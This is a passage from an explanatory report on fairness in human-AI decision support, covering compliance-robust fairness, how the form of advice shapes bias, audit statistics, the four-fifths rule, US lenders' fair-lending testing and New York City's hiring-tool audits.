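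This is enough because neither group's lead can exceed 20 points. Group A starts with a lead of 20 points, which cannot grow because following the tool never lowers group B's rate or raises group A's. Group B may overtake group A, and its lead is largest when officers follow every recommendation. The gap is then the tool's own gap, which is at most 20 points.

Each condition is also necessary. If the tool's own gap is larger than the officers', following every recommendation widens the gap. If the tool recommends applicants of some kind in group B less often than officers approve them, officers who follow it only for those applicants lower group B's approval rate and leave group A's unchanged. The same argument works in reverse for group A.

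A developer therefore has to check each kind of applicant as well as the group average. Suppose half of group B's repayers are employed and half are self-employed, and officers approve 60% of the employed and 40% of the self-employed. A tool that recommends approving 80% of the employed and 30% of the self-employed raises the average from 50% to 55% if officers always follow it. But if they follow it only for self-employed people, they will approve just 45% of group B's repayers, and the gap will be 25 points.

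The guarantee also holds if officers follow advice at random or use a weighted average of the tool's recommendation and their own judgment. It does not prevent levelling down. A tool that recommended 30% of group A's repayers and 50% of group B's would meet all three conditions, so a bank that uses this criterion should also set a minimum rate for each group.

### Finding the most accurate tool that qualifies

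To find the best tool, the developer solves an optimisation problem:

minimise *L*(*π*), subject to the three conditions

where *L* measures the policy's errors. Ge and colleagues show that the solution is often simple. The developer starts with the officers' own policy and moves it towards the most accurate policy wherever that means recommending more people in group B or fewer in group A. Everywhere else, the tool keeps the officers' own rates. If the result has a gap no larger than the officers', it is the most accurate tool that qualifies.

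Suppose that officers who do not see the three scores from the lending example approve the shares of applicants below. The most accurate policy recommends everyone with a score of 80% and nobody else.

| Score | Group A: officers alone | Group A: tool | Group B: officers alone | Group B: tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 75% | 60% | 100% |
| 40% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 50% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
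| True positive rate | 70% | 60% | 50% | 74% |

If officers follow this tool completely, repaid loans rise from 620 to 656 and defaults fall from 440 to 324. The officers' total mistakes, counting both defaults and rejected applicants who would have repaid, fall from 820 to 668. Officers who follow the original tool completely make 460 mistakes, so the guarantee reduces accuracy.

Where the tool only repeats the officers' rate, the bank could show no recommendation and let officers decide as before. The tool would then give recommendations for applicants with scores of 80% in group B but not in group A, which is hard to defend in US lending for the same reason as separate group thresholds. A tool that ignores group membership can also qualify if its rate for every kind of applicant lies between the officers' rates for the two groups. In this example, the best such tool makes 769 mistakes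 and has to choose applicants at random within each score.

The method also needs a good estimate of what officers do without the tool. If the estimate is wrong by up to *ε* for some applicants, the final gap can exceed the officers' original gap by up to 4*ε*. Errors of 2 points could turn a gap of 20 points into 28. A supplier needs the bank's past decisions to make this estimate, so it cannot deliver the same compliance-robust tool to every customer.

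If the officers' own gap is zero, only a tool that copies them exactly qualifies. Any other tool would change at least one group's rate, and officers could create a gap by following it for that group alone. The guarantee is therefore most useful where human decisions are clearly unequal.

### When the goals conflict

Ge and colleagues prove that a tool sometimes cannot be compliance-robustly fair, fair in isolation, and at least as accurate as the human all at once. In their example, the only information about applicants is their group. Suppose 90% of group A and 10% of group B would repay, and officers approve 90% of group A and 5% of group B. The error is the average squared difference between an applicant's chance of approval and the outcome, which is 1 for repayment and 0 for default.

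| Policy | Approval rates (A, B) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 90%, 5% | 0.091 |
| Most accurate policy | 90%, 10% | 0.090 |
| Best policy with equal rates | 50%, 50% | 0.250 |

The most accurate policy is compliance-robustly fair because it only raises group B's rate, but it leaves an 80-point gap. Any policy with equal rates makes far more errors than the officers did. The conflict arises because the officers are already close to the most accurate policy, which is very unequal.

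Ge and colleagues conclude that it may be better to give up fairness in isolation. This is reasonable in their example, but few lenders face groups that differ so much or employ officers who predict so well. In the lending example, a tool can meet all three goals. A blend of about 59% the qualifying tool and 41% the officers' rates gives both groups a true positive rate of 64% and makes about 731 mistakes, still fewer than the officers' 820. A developer should look for such a tool before dropping either kind of fairness.

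### A simulation with Virginia's judges

Ge and colleagues tested the method on Virginia's sentencing records. They used 15,106 decisions from before the state introduced its risk tool to estimate how each judge decided alone, and 7,327 later decisions to estimate when each judge followed advice. They then simulated how 170 judges would decide given different recommendations. They defined a "qualified" defendant as one who did not reoffend within three years, and the favourable outcome as a reduced sentence.

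| Recommendations | Judges whose racial gap widened | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance-robust | 2 of 170, by a negligible amount | Better for almost every judge |
| Most accurate | 54% | Significantly better |
| Fair in isolation | 14% | Better on average, worse for 27% of judges |

With the tools that were not compliance-robust, the judges whose gaps widened most were more likely to accept lenient advice when the defendant was White. The compliance-robust tool kept this pattern from widening the gap.

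The simulation assumes that judges would follow the new recommendations in the same cases as the old ones. The percentages depend on this assumption, though the mathematical guarantee holds without it. The simulation also suggests that Virginia's actual tool reduced fairness and accuracy for nearly every judge, whereas Stevenson and Doleac detected no statewide change in racial disparities. The ranking of the three methods is therefore more believable than the exact figures.

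### Hiding group membership from the prediction

Compliance-robust fairness makes no assumption about why decision makers follow or reject advice. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) instead models a person who starts with a mistaken belief about the groups and learns from a prediction. It shows that leaving group membership out of the prediction can make this person's decisions more unequal.

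Suppose an officer believes that, among applicants with identical files, people in group A are 20 percentage points more likely to repay. The true difference is 5 points. A prediction that averages both groups together corrects the officer's view of applicants in general, but contains no information about the difference between groups. The officer therefore still estimates a difference of 20 points. If the prediction uses each group's own average, the expected difference in the officer's estimates is

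(*σ*²*δ* + (*n*/2)*τ*²Δ) / (*σ*² + (*n*/2)*τ*²)

where *δ* is the difference the officer believes in, Δ is the true difference, *n* is the number of past records (half from each group), *σ* is how much individual outcomes vary and *τ* is how uncertain the officer is about each group's average. With 200 records, *σ* at 50 points and *τ* at 10 points, the result is 8 points.

| Who decides | Difference with a group-blind prediction | Difference with a group-specific prediction |
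|---|---|---|
| The bank applies the prediction automatically | 0 points | 5 points |
| The officer combines it with the mistaken belief | 20 points | 8 points |

The model assumes that the records are accurate and that the officer wants to predict well. Group-specific predictions would not correct an officer who dislikes group B, and predictions from biased records could confirm a prejudice. Group-specific predictions also carry an obvious legal risk in US lending. It may be safer to show officers evidence that a score of 40% means the same repayment rate in both groups, although Gillis and colleagues did not test this.

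An experiment tested the basic idea with 1,241 people, who made 14,248 guesses in total about how others had scored in a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of a comparison group, which was everyone, people of a similar age, or people of a similar age and education. In three of the six conditions, the average covered only people of the test-taker's own gender.

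Women had scored slightly higher than men overall. Participants who saw mixed-gender averages guessed lower scores for women than for men, while those who saw gender-specific averages guessed about the same for both. These preliminary results fit the model's prediction but seem to have a different cause. Participants who saw mixed averages gave similar guesses for women and men of the same age and education. Gender-specific averages raised the guesses for women, making them more accurate but widening the gap between women and men in this comparison. Participants had apparently misunderstood how education relates to maths scores, rather than underrating women with the same background as men. The experiment is good evidence that group information changes people's judgements, but weaker evidence that it corrects prejudice.

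### Showing a score or a recommendation

A recommendation has a value judgement built into its threshold. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on decision support, points out that a score or warning leaves that judgement to the user. But choosing what to measure also involves a value judgement.

The form of the advice can also affect how much of a tool's bias people copy. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to respond to summaries of calls to an imaginary crisis line. Each call described a man in a mental health emergency, and participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion. Some participants got advice from a language model that the researchers had trained to suggest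 calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men.

Without advice, participants showed no detectable bias. The table gives the odds of calling the police for a Black man compared with a White man, where 1 means no difference.

| Participants | Biased recommendation, such as "you should call for police help" | Biased warning, such as "flagged for risk of violence" |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 1.54 (95% interval 1.06 to 2.25) | 1.12 (0.76 to 1.65) |
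| Non-experts | 1.55 (1.13 to 2.11) | 1.02 (0.73 to 1.42) |

An odds ratio of 1.54 would raise a 30% chance of a police call to about 40%. The results for religion were similar. The interval for clinicians who saw warnings includes 1.54, so a warning may not protect against racial bias as well as the averages suggest.

Unbiased advice also had less influence when it was given as a warning. An unbiased recommendation to call the police nearly tripled the odds that participants would do so. An unbiased warning raised those odds by 57% among clinicians and had no clear effect on non-experts. A bank that wants its officers to follow a carefully tested tool may therefore prefer recommendations. If the bank is less sure of the tool, a warning or score makes more sense. It should still test the effect on decisions, since showing scores can widen a gap between groups by leading officers to give risk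 more weight.

### Giving advice before or after a first judgement

Some systems ask the user for a provisional decision before showing any advice, while others show the advice first. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises research on both orders. People who see the advice first decide faster and feel more confident, but are more likely to rely on it too much. People who decide first are better at resisting wrong advice, but experts then make less use of advice that is more accurate than their own judgement. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, also found that people relied less on wrong advice when they decided first, though it cites a similar earlier experiment in which the order made no detectable difference.

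Asking people to decide before they see a recommendation does not guarantee equal treatment. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes an experiment in which participants predicted criminal risk and then saw an algorithm's assessment. When the assessment was higher than their own, they raised their estimates more for Black defendants than for White ones. With another version of the system, which learned when to offer advice, the racial gaps in both error rates were smaller than the algorithm's own.

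A first judgement also lets the bank measure compliance. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the standard sequence of initial prediction, advice and final decision, and compares the two human answers to calculate reliance. A bank could use the same records to see whether officers change their minds more often for one group. If officers take the first judgements seriously and do not just wait for the advice, these judgements would also show how officers decide alone, which is information the compliance-robust method requires.

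### Asking for reasons

Requiring a reason for every override makes overriding harder, which helps only if the overrides are bad. In Pennsylvania, child welfare workers' overrides reduced racial disparity. *Better Together?* (2025), a child protection experiment, estimates that human oversight also reduced ethnic, gender and socioeconomic disparities. Discouraging overrides in such work could therefore increase these disparities.

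Virginia's judges had to explain a sentence in writing only if it fell outside the official guidelines. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) points out that the state added the risk tool's recommendation to the sentences the guidelines allowed, so a judge could follow or ignore a recommendation of leniency without explaining either choice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a defendant's race, age, marital status and employment all predicted whether judges departed from the advice. If judges never recorded their reasons for departing, nobody can compare those reasons across defendants.

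Written reasons might not have reduced the disparity because, as *Cybernetic and Epistemic* acknowledges, people can invent a respectable reason after they have decided. The paper recommends a justification for both the tool's advice and the human's response, even when the human follows the advice. A bank could ask officers to choose a reason, such as "income not verified", from a short list before they enter their decision. It could then check whether officers accept the same reason as often for group B as for group A. Choosing from a list is quicker than writing free text and makes the answers easier to compare, but officers may just pick the most convenient item.

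### Explaining the recommendation

Suppliers often hope that explanations will help people catch a tool's mistakes. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) tested this with 600 people, who read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. The AI misclassified six of the biographies, always in line with stereotypes, labelling female professors as teachers and male teachers as professors. Everyone saw the same recommendations, but one group saw no explanation, another saw highlighted words about the work, such as "research", and a third saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband".

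Neither explanation improved participants' accuracy, which was 59% without an explanation, 57% with work-related words and 58% with gendered words. But the explanations changed how often participants made mistakes about women and men. Without an explanation, participants wrongly labelled 41% of women professors and 22% of men professors as teachers. Work-related words widened this 19-point gap, while gendered words narrowed it to 10 points because participants made more of these mistakes about men and fewer about women.

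The explanations mainly affected how much people trusted the AI. Participants who thought it least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, while those who thought it fairest overrode 31%. Distrust led people to reject right and wrong recommendations alike. A supplier could therefore get officers to follow more recommendations by hiding suspicious inputs from an explanation, without making the tool any fairer. The test used a deliberately poor AI and participants who were not recruiters, but suppliers still have good reason to measure how an explanation affects decisions before counting it as a safeguard.

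An explanation can instead describe the tool's bias directly. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) showed 48 non-experts a chart of how strongly an AI supposedly favoured one racial group and which inputs contributed to this. Participants decided whether to parole people described in profiles based on COMPAS data, which the researchers had altered so that reoffending was equally common across race and sex. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with the AI's recommendations, and some with both the recommendations and the chart.

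| Measure | Alone | With recommendations | With recommendations and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Accuracy gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Accuracy gap by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, but differences in the number of decisions could explain why the gaps in accuracy between racial groups fell. They measured the size of each participant's gap but not its direction, so random mistakes also count as bias. With eight decisions, the accuracy for each racial group is based on only four decisions. A completely unbiased person who is right 60% of the time would have an average gap of about 27 percentage points after 8 decisions, 20 after 16 and 14 after 32. They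 report that a simulation before the study found that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect, but the measured gaps are no larger than these chance values.

The average precision of participants' decisions to deny parole also rose, from 45% when they decided alone to 63% with the chart. But the 45% figure is probably an artefact of averaging over participants who denied parole to very few people. Half of the people in the profiles reoffended, so decisions that are 60% accurate overall must have a precision of at least 55% across all participants.

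The recommendations were right exactly half the time, and a random number generator produced the bias figures in the charts. The study therefore cannot show how people would respond to accurate information about a useful tool. A better test would give every participant the same number of decisions in each condition, use a tool with a known bias, and check whether the chart helps people reject the tool's unfair recommendations while keeping the good ones.

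## Auditing before release and during use

An audit is a documented test of a tool's disparities against a stated criterion. In the parole experiment, an unbiased person could have looked biased by chance, and an unbiased lending tool could too when a bank tests it. The bank therefore has to distinguish real disparities from chance ones, first in the tool's recommendations and later in the decisions that loan officers make with them.

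### The audit procedure

A supplier or a bank can audit a tool in six steps:

1. Write down the criterion, the tolerance and the threshold before seeing any results. For the lending tool, this could be true positive rates within 5 percentage points of each other at a threshold of 70%.
2. List the groups to compare, including combinations such as women in group B.
3. Test the finished tool on records that nobody used to train, adjust or choose it.
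4. Report every gap with its margin of error and the number of people behind it.
5. Name someone who can block the release and whose pay does not depend on it.
6. After launch, repeat the test on the final human decisions.

An auditor who sees the results before choosing a fairness criterion can pick one that the tool meets. The original lending tool has equal precision in both groups, so the auditor could report precision and leave out the true positive rates. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar worry called "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors select the data or the model that gives the best figures.

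The tolerance cannot be zero. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) points out that two predicted probabilities are rarely exactly equal in real data, so almost every tool would fail a test for perfect equality.

### How certain a measured gap is

For a gap in true positive rates, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √[TPR<sub>A</sub>(1 − TPR<sub>A</sub>)/*n*<sub>A</sub> + TPR<sub>B</sub>(1 − TPR<sub>B</sub>)/*n*<sub>B</sub>]

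where *n* is the number of repayers tested in each group. In the lending example, this is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/600 + 0.6 × 0.4/400), or 5.8 points. If the test data had only 40 repayers from group B, the margin would be 15.5 points. Adding records from group A would barely help, since even an unlimited number would leave a margin of 15.2 points.

The table uses a tolerance of 5 points. A tool passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside it.

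| Repayers tested (A, B) | True positive rates (A, B) | Gap, points (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600, 400 | 80%, 60% | 20 (14.2 to 25.8) | Fails |
| 600, 40 | 80%, 60% | 20 (4.5 to 35.5) | Unclear |
| 600, 400 | 80%, 78% | 2 (−3.2 to 7.2) | Unclear |
| 2,400, 1,600 | 80%, 78% | 2 (−0.6 to 4.6) | Passes |

The third row doesn't count as a pass, even though the measured gap is only 2 points, because a supplier who could pass every statistically insignificant gap would have a reason to test as few people as possible. With 40 repayers from group B, even a gap of 15 points would pass. If the result is unclear, the supplier should say so and not claim that the tool is fair by default for that group until it has more records.

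### Combinations of groups

Comparing one characteristic at a time can hide a large gap. Suppose groups A and B each contain equal numbers of creditworthy men and women. The tool recommends 80% of the men and 60% of the women in group A, but 60% of the men and 80% of the women in group B. The recommendation rate is then 70% for each group and each sex, so both comparisons show no gap, although the rate for women in group A and men in group B is 20 percentage points lower than for the other two subgroups.

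Testing every combination makes each sample smaller, and the extra comparisons produce more false alarms. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups, there are 14 combinations, so an auditor who compares the largest with each of the others makes 13 comparisons. If no real gaps existed and the comparisons were independent, the chance of finding at least one "significant" gap would be 49%. To bring that chance back to about 5%, the auditor can use 2.89 instead of 1.96 in the formula, which makes every margin about 50% wider.

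That can hide real gaps in small groups. A reasonable compromise is to choose a few combinations in advance for the pass-or-fail decision and treat any other large gap as a lead to check on new records.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known tolerance is the four-fifths rule, which originated in California in 1972 and appears in the federal hiring guidelines. A tool passes if every group's impact ratio, its selection rate divided by the highest group's, is at least 0.8. The lending tool recommends 30% of group B and 60% of group A, so group B's impact ratio is 0.5 and the tool fails.

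Passing proves little, as these invented cases show.

| Case | Selection rates (A, B) | Impact ratio | What the ratio misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lending tool also recommends 180 people in group B who will default | 60%, 48% | 0.80 | The true positive rates are still 80% and 60% |
| A lender approves most applicants | 90%, 75% | 0.83 | The lender rejects people in group B 2.5 times as often |
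| A hiring tool scores 1,000 people per group, and the auditor counts everyone above the median | 52%, 48% | 0.92 | The employer interviews only the top 10%, where the rates are 14% and 6% |
| An employer has 10,000 applicants per group | 50%, 41% | 0.82 | The margin of error is 1.4 points, so chance cannot explain the gap |

Failing the four-fifths rule does not prove discrimination either, since even a perfect lending tool would have a ratio of only 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues note that the EEOC calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A low ratio is at most evidence for the first step of a disparate impact claim.

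*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) criticises software developers for treating the ratio as the legal test, and favours tests of statistical significance. These tests avoid the problem in the last row of the table, but in large samples they can flag gaps that have little practical importance. With a million applicants per group, for example, a gap of only 0.2 points can be significant. An auditor should therefore report both the size of a gap and its margin of error.

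### Monitoring the final decisions

After launch, the gap in final decisions may grow for several reasons. JDI warns that a wider disparity after an organisation adopts a tool does not by itself identify the source of the unfairness. To find the source, the bank needs a record of each case that contains:

- the version of the tool, its threshold and the inputs it received
- the score and recommendation that the officer saw
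- the officer's first judgement, if the bank asks for one before showing the advice
- the final decision, its date and who made it
- the reason for any override
- the later outcome, such as repayment or default
- the applicant's group, stored where the officer cannot see it.

The bank can then calculate the gap in recommendations and the gap in decisions for the same applicants. If only the gap in decisions has grown, the cause is probably the way officers use the tool. If both have grown, either the tool or the applicants have changed, and the bank can find out which by running the old version on the new applicants.

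Small monthly samples make overrides hard to judge. Suppose officers reject 3 of 60 recommended applicants from group A in one month and 6 of 40 from group B. The override rates are 5% and 15%, but the margin of error on this 10-point gap is about 12 points. If the same rates continue for ten months, the margin falls to about 4 points and the difference is clear. The bank should decide beforehand when to act, because testing for significance every month makes a false alarm more likely.

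The bank cannot measure true positive rates directly in the final decisions because it does not observe outcomes for rejected applicants. It can compare approval rates among applicants with the same score. It can also approve a random sample of applicants below the threshold and use their outcomes to estimate the missing ones.

### How US lenders test their models

US lenders have run programmes like this for decades, mostly in confidence. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews about these programmes with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Every interviewee from a lender covered by fair lending law described a dedicated team for preventing discrimination.

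The team usually starts by rating a model's risk. Models that approve loans or set prices directly affect customers, so they get the most thorough tests. Reviewers then remove protected characteristics from the inputs, ask whether each remaining input has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, and calculate how closely it correlates with a protected characteristic. According to a former regulator, lenders often keep a green list of inputs that developers may use, a yellow list of inputs that need more analysis, and a red list of banned inputs.

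For the riskiest models, lenders also compare results across groups, using measures such as impact ratios and differences in average scores. One lender compares a model's predicted default rates with each group's past default rates, and rates the model as low risk if it does not widen the difference between groups. This is a weak test, because a model that reproduced biased records would pass it. The lending tool would also pass despite a 20-point difference in true positive rates, because its scores correctly predict default rates of 40% and 60%.

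When a model shows a disparity, most of the lenders look for a fairer one by removing one input at a time and retraining. Many interviewees thought this "drop-one" method was too weak for complex models, where other inputs can often replace the missing one. A few lenders instead train thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one that loses no more than 1% to 2% in performance.

Nobody knows how often a fairer model replaces the original. Black and colleagues' interview guide for engineers included this question, but their paper reports no count. The interviews suggest replacement is often difficult because business executives make the final choice and may keep the original model if they accept the legal risk. Some modelling teams also refuse any loss of performance. One interviewee objected that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% to 5% before they retrain it, so they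 could accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. This is a fair point, although lenders recover the lost performance when they retrain, and the loss from choosing a fairer model would last as long as that model is in use.

Many lenders also keep group data away from the people who build models, so that nobody can accuse the lenders of using race in lending decisions. At one lender, builders whose model failed a test learned only that they had to change it. Another lender gives builders a program that estimates disparities without revealing anyone's group. The lender limits how often they can run it, because repeated runs could indirectly reveal demographic information. The limit probably also keeps builders from tuning a model to the test records.

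### The role of government examiners

The strongest motive for this work was the prospect of a government examination. Examiners can inspect a lender routinely, without a complaint or suspicion of wrongdoing. A lawyer at one lender said the company searched for fairer models more to avoid an unpleasant examination than to reduce the risk of lawsuits.

Examiners' expectations also limited the work. One engineer said lenders tested mainly for race and sex and had little interest in other protected characteristics because regulators seemed satisfied. Regulators gave no exact standard for a disparity or an acceptable loss of performance. Some lenders used this freedom to try better methods, while others concentrated on documents justifying the disparities they had found. One lender often skipped statistical tests when a model used ordinary credit data.

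The study did not include small lenders or state regulators, and interviewees may have described their own employers' work favourably. The interviews also took place before the change to Regulation B. Even before that change, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had announced that it would stop bias supervision based solely on statistics. Programmes that depend on examiners' questions may shrink as a result.

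### New York City's hiring audits

New York City relies on publication instead of examinations. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers to have an independent auditor test certain hiring and promotion tools every year, to publish a summary of the results, and to notify candidates. The auditor reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

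Many decision-support tools fall outside New York City's AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement. A recruiter who gives a score the same weight as several other factors does not trigger an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet this test, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) named their study, *Null Compliance*, after this problem.

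Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for the published audits. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and these covered only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone.

In the 13 reports that Wright and colleagues had found earlier, 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because the reports averaged about 30 ratios each, so a typical report could easily include a low one even if 96% of all ratios passed.

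The data behind the audits were often poor. Employers may pool their data with other users of the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applicants' results, and in one case the auditor generated the scores with random numbers, so that audit provides no evidence about the tool. Most audits also gave no version number or similar detail, so Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell whether a change in results from 2023 to 2024 came from the tool.

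Enforcement was weak too. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the head of the responsible city agency told the City Council that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the work and had received few complaints. The state comptroller's December 2025 audit suggests one reason complaints were few. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

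The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, and it can impose fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described his plan to regulate AI partly by enforcing existing laws. These changes make enforcement more likely, but they do not fix the law's narrow scope or the lack of a minimum standard.

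Examiners can inspect a lender's programme, but the public cannot see their findings. Job applicants in New York can read the published ratios, but hardly anyone checked them for the first two years. Publishing results that an examiner has verified would address both weaknesses.

### Who carries out the audit

The people with the best access to a tool often have the strongest reasons to approve it.

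| Auditor | Access | Incentives |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's or user's own team | Potentially the model, its data and the final decisions | Managers can overrule the team or keep its results private |
| A firm that the vendor or employer pays | Whatever the client provides | The firm wants the client to hire it again |
| A government examiner | Records that the organisation must provide | No fee from the organisation, but priorities change with the government |
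| An outside researcher | Published figures, or the tool's outputs if the owner agrees | Free to publish bad results, but the owner can refuse access |

One auditing firm in Gerchick and colleagues' sample said tools had "passed" even when it lacked group data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this firm had failed a tool. This could be because clients pay the firm, but employers may also have abandoned tools that failed before they had to publish the audits.

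Internal testing is best for finding and fixing a problem, because the team can change the target, the inputs or the model. It is much less convincing to a buyer, especially when the vendor keeps the data confidential, as Workday has done. A buyer should ask for the internal results and also ask that an outside auditor repeat the main test on data the vendor did not select.

### Auditing with limited access or data

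A buyer can learn a lot from a tool's outputs alone. McConvey and colleagues propose "error-type profiling", which means counting how many people in each group experience each kind of error. The bank would report that the lending tool misses 120 creditworthy people in group A and 160 in group B. Loan officers and applicants may find these counts easier to understand than a difference in rates.

An auditor without access to the model can also run matched-pair tests. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies the same idea to individual hiring decisions and sends suspicious ones to a human reviewer. The auditor must choose how large an effect counts as suspicious. If this threshold is too low, reviewers get too many cases, and if it is too high, they miss harmful ones. A threshold that worked on one dataset worked poorly on another, so each employer needs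 to set its own using a sample of decisions that people have already checked.

When some applicants' groups are unknown, the auditor can calculate the best and worst possible results. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants received a recommendation and *x* other applicants have no recorded group, Gerchick and colleagues calculate that

*s*/(*n* + *x*) ≤ group's selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

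Suppose a tool recommends 600 of 1,000 people in group A and 500 of 1,000 in group B, so its impact ratio is 0.83. Another 200 applicants did not state their group. If they all belong to group B, group B's selection rate could be from 42% to 58%. The impact ratio could then be from 0.69 to 0.97, so the auditor cannot tell whether the tool passes the four-fifths rule.

Of the New York audits, 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Where Gerchick and colleagues knew how many were missing, they tested a worst case that assigned all the missing applicants to one group at a time. Under that assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else. The worst case is unlikely, but people who withhold their race may well differ from those who state it. An auditor who publishes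 the range under each assumption lets the buyer see how much the result depends on the people who did not answer.
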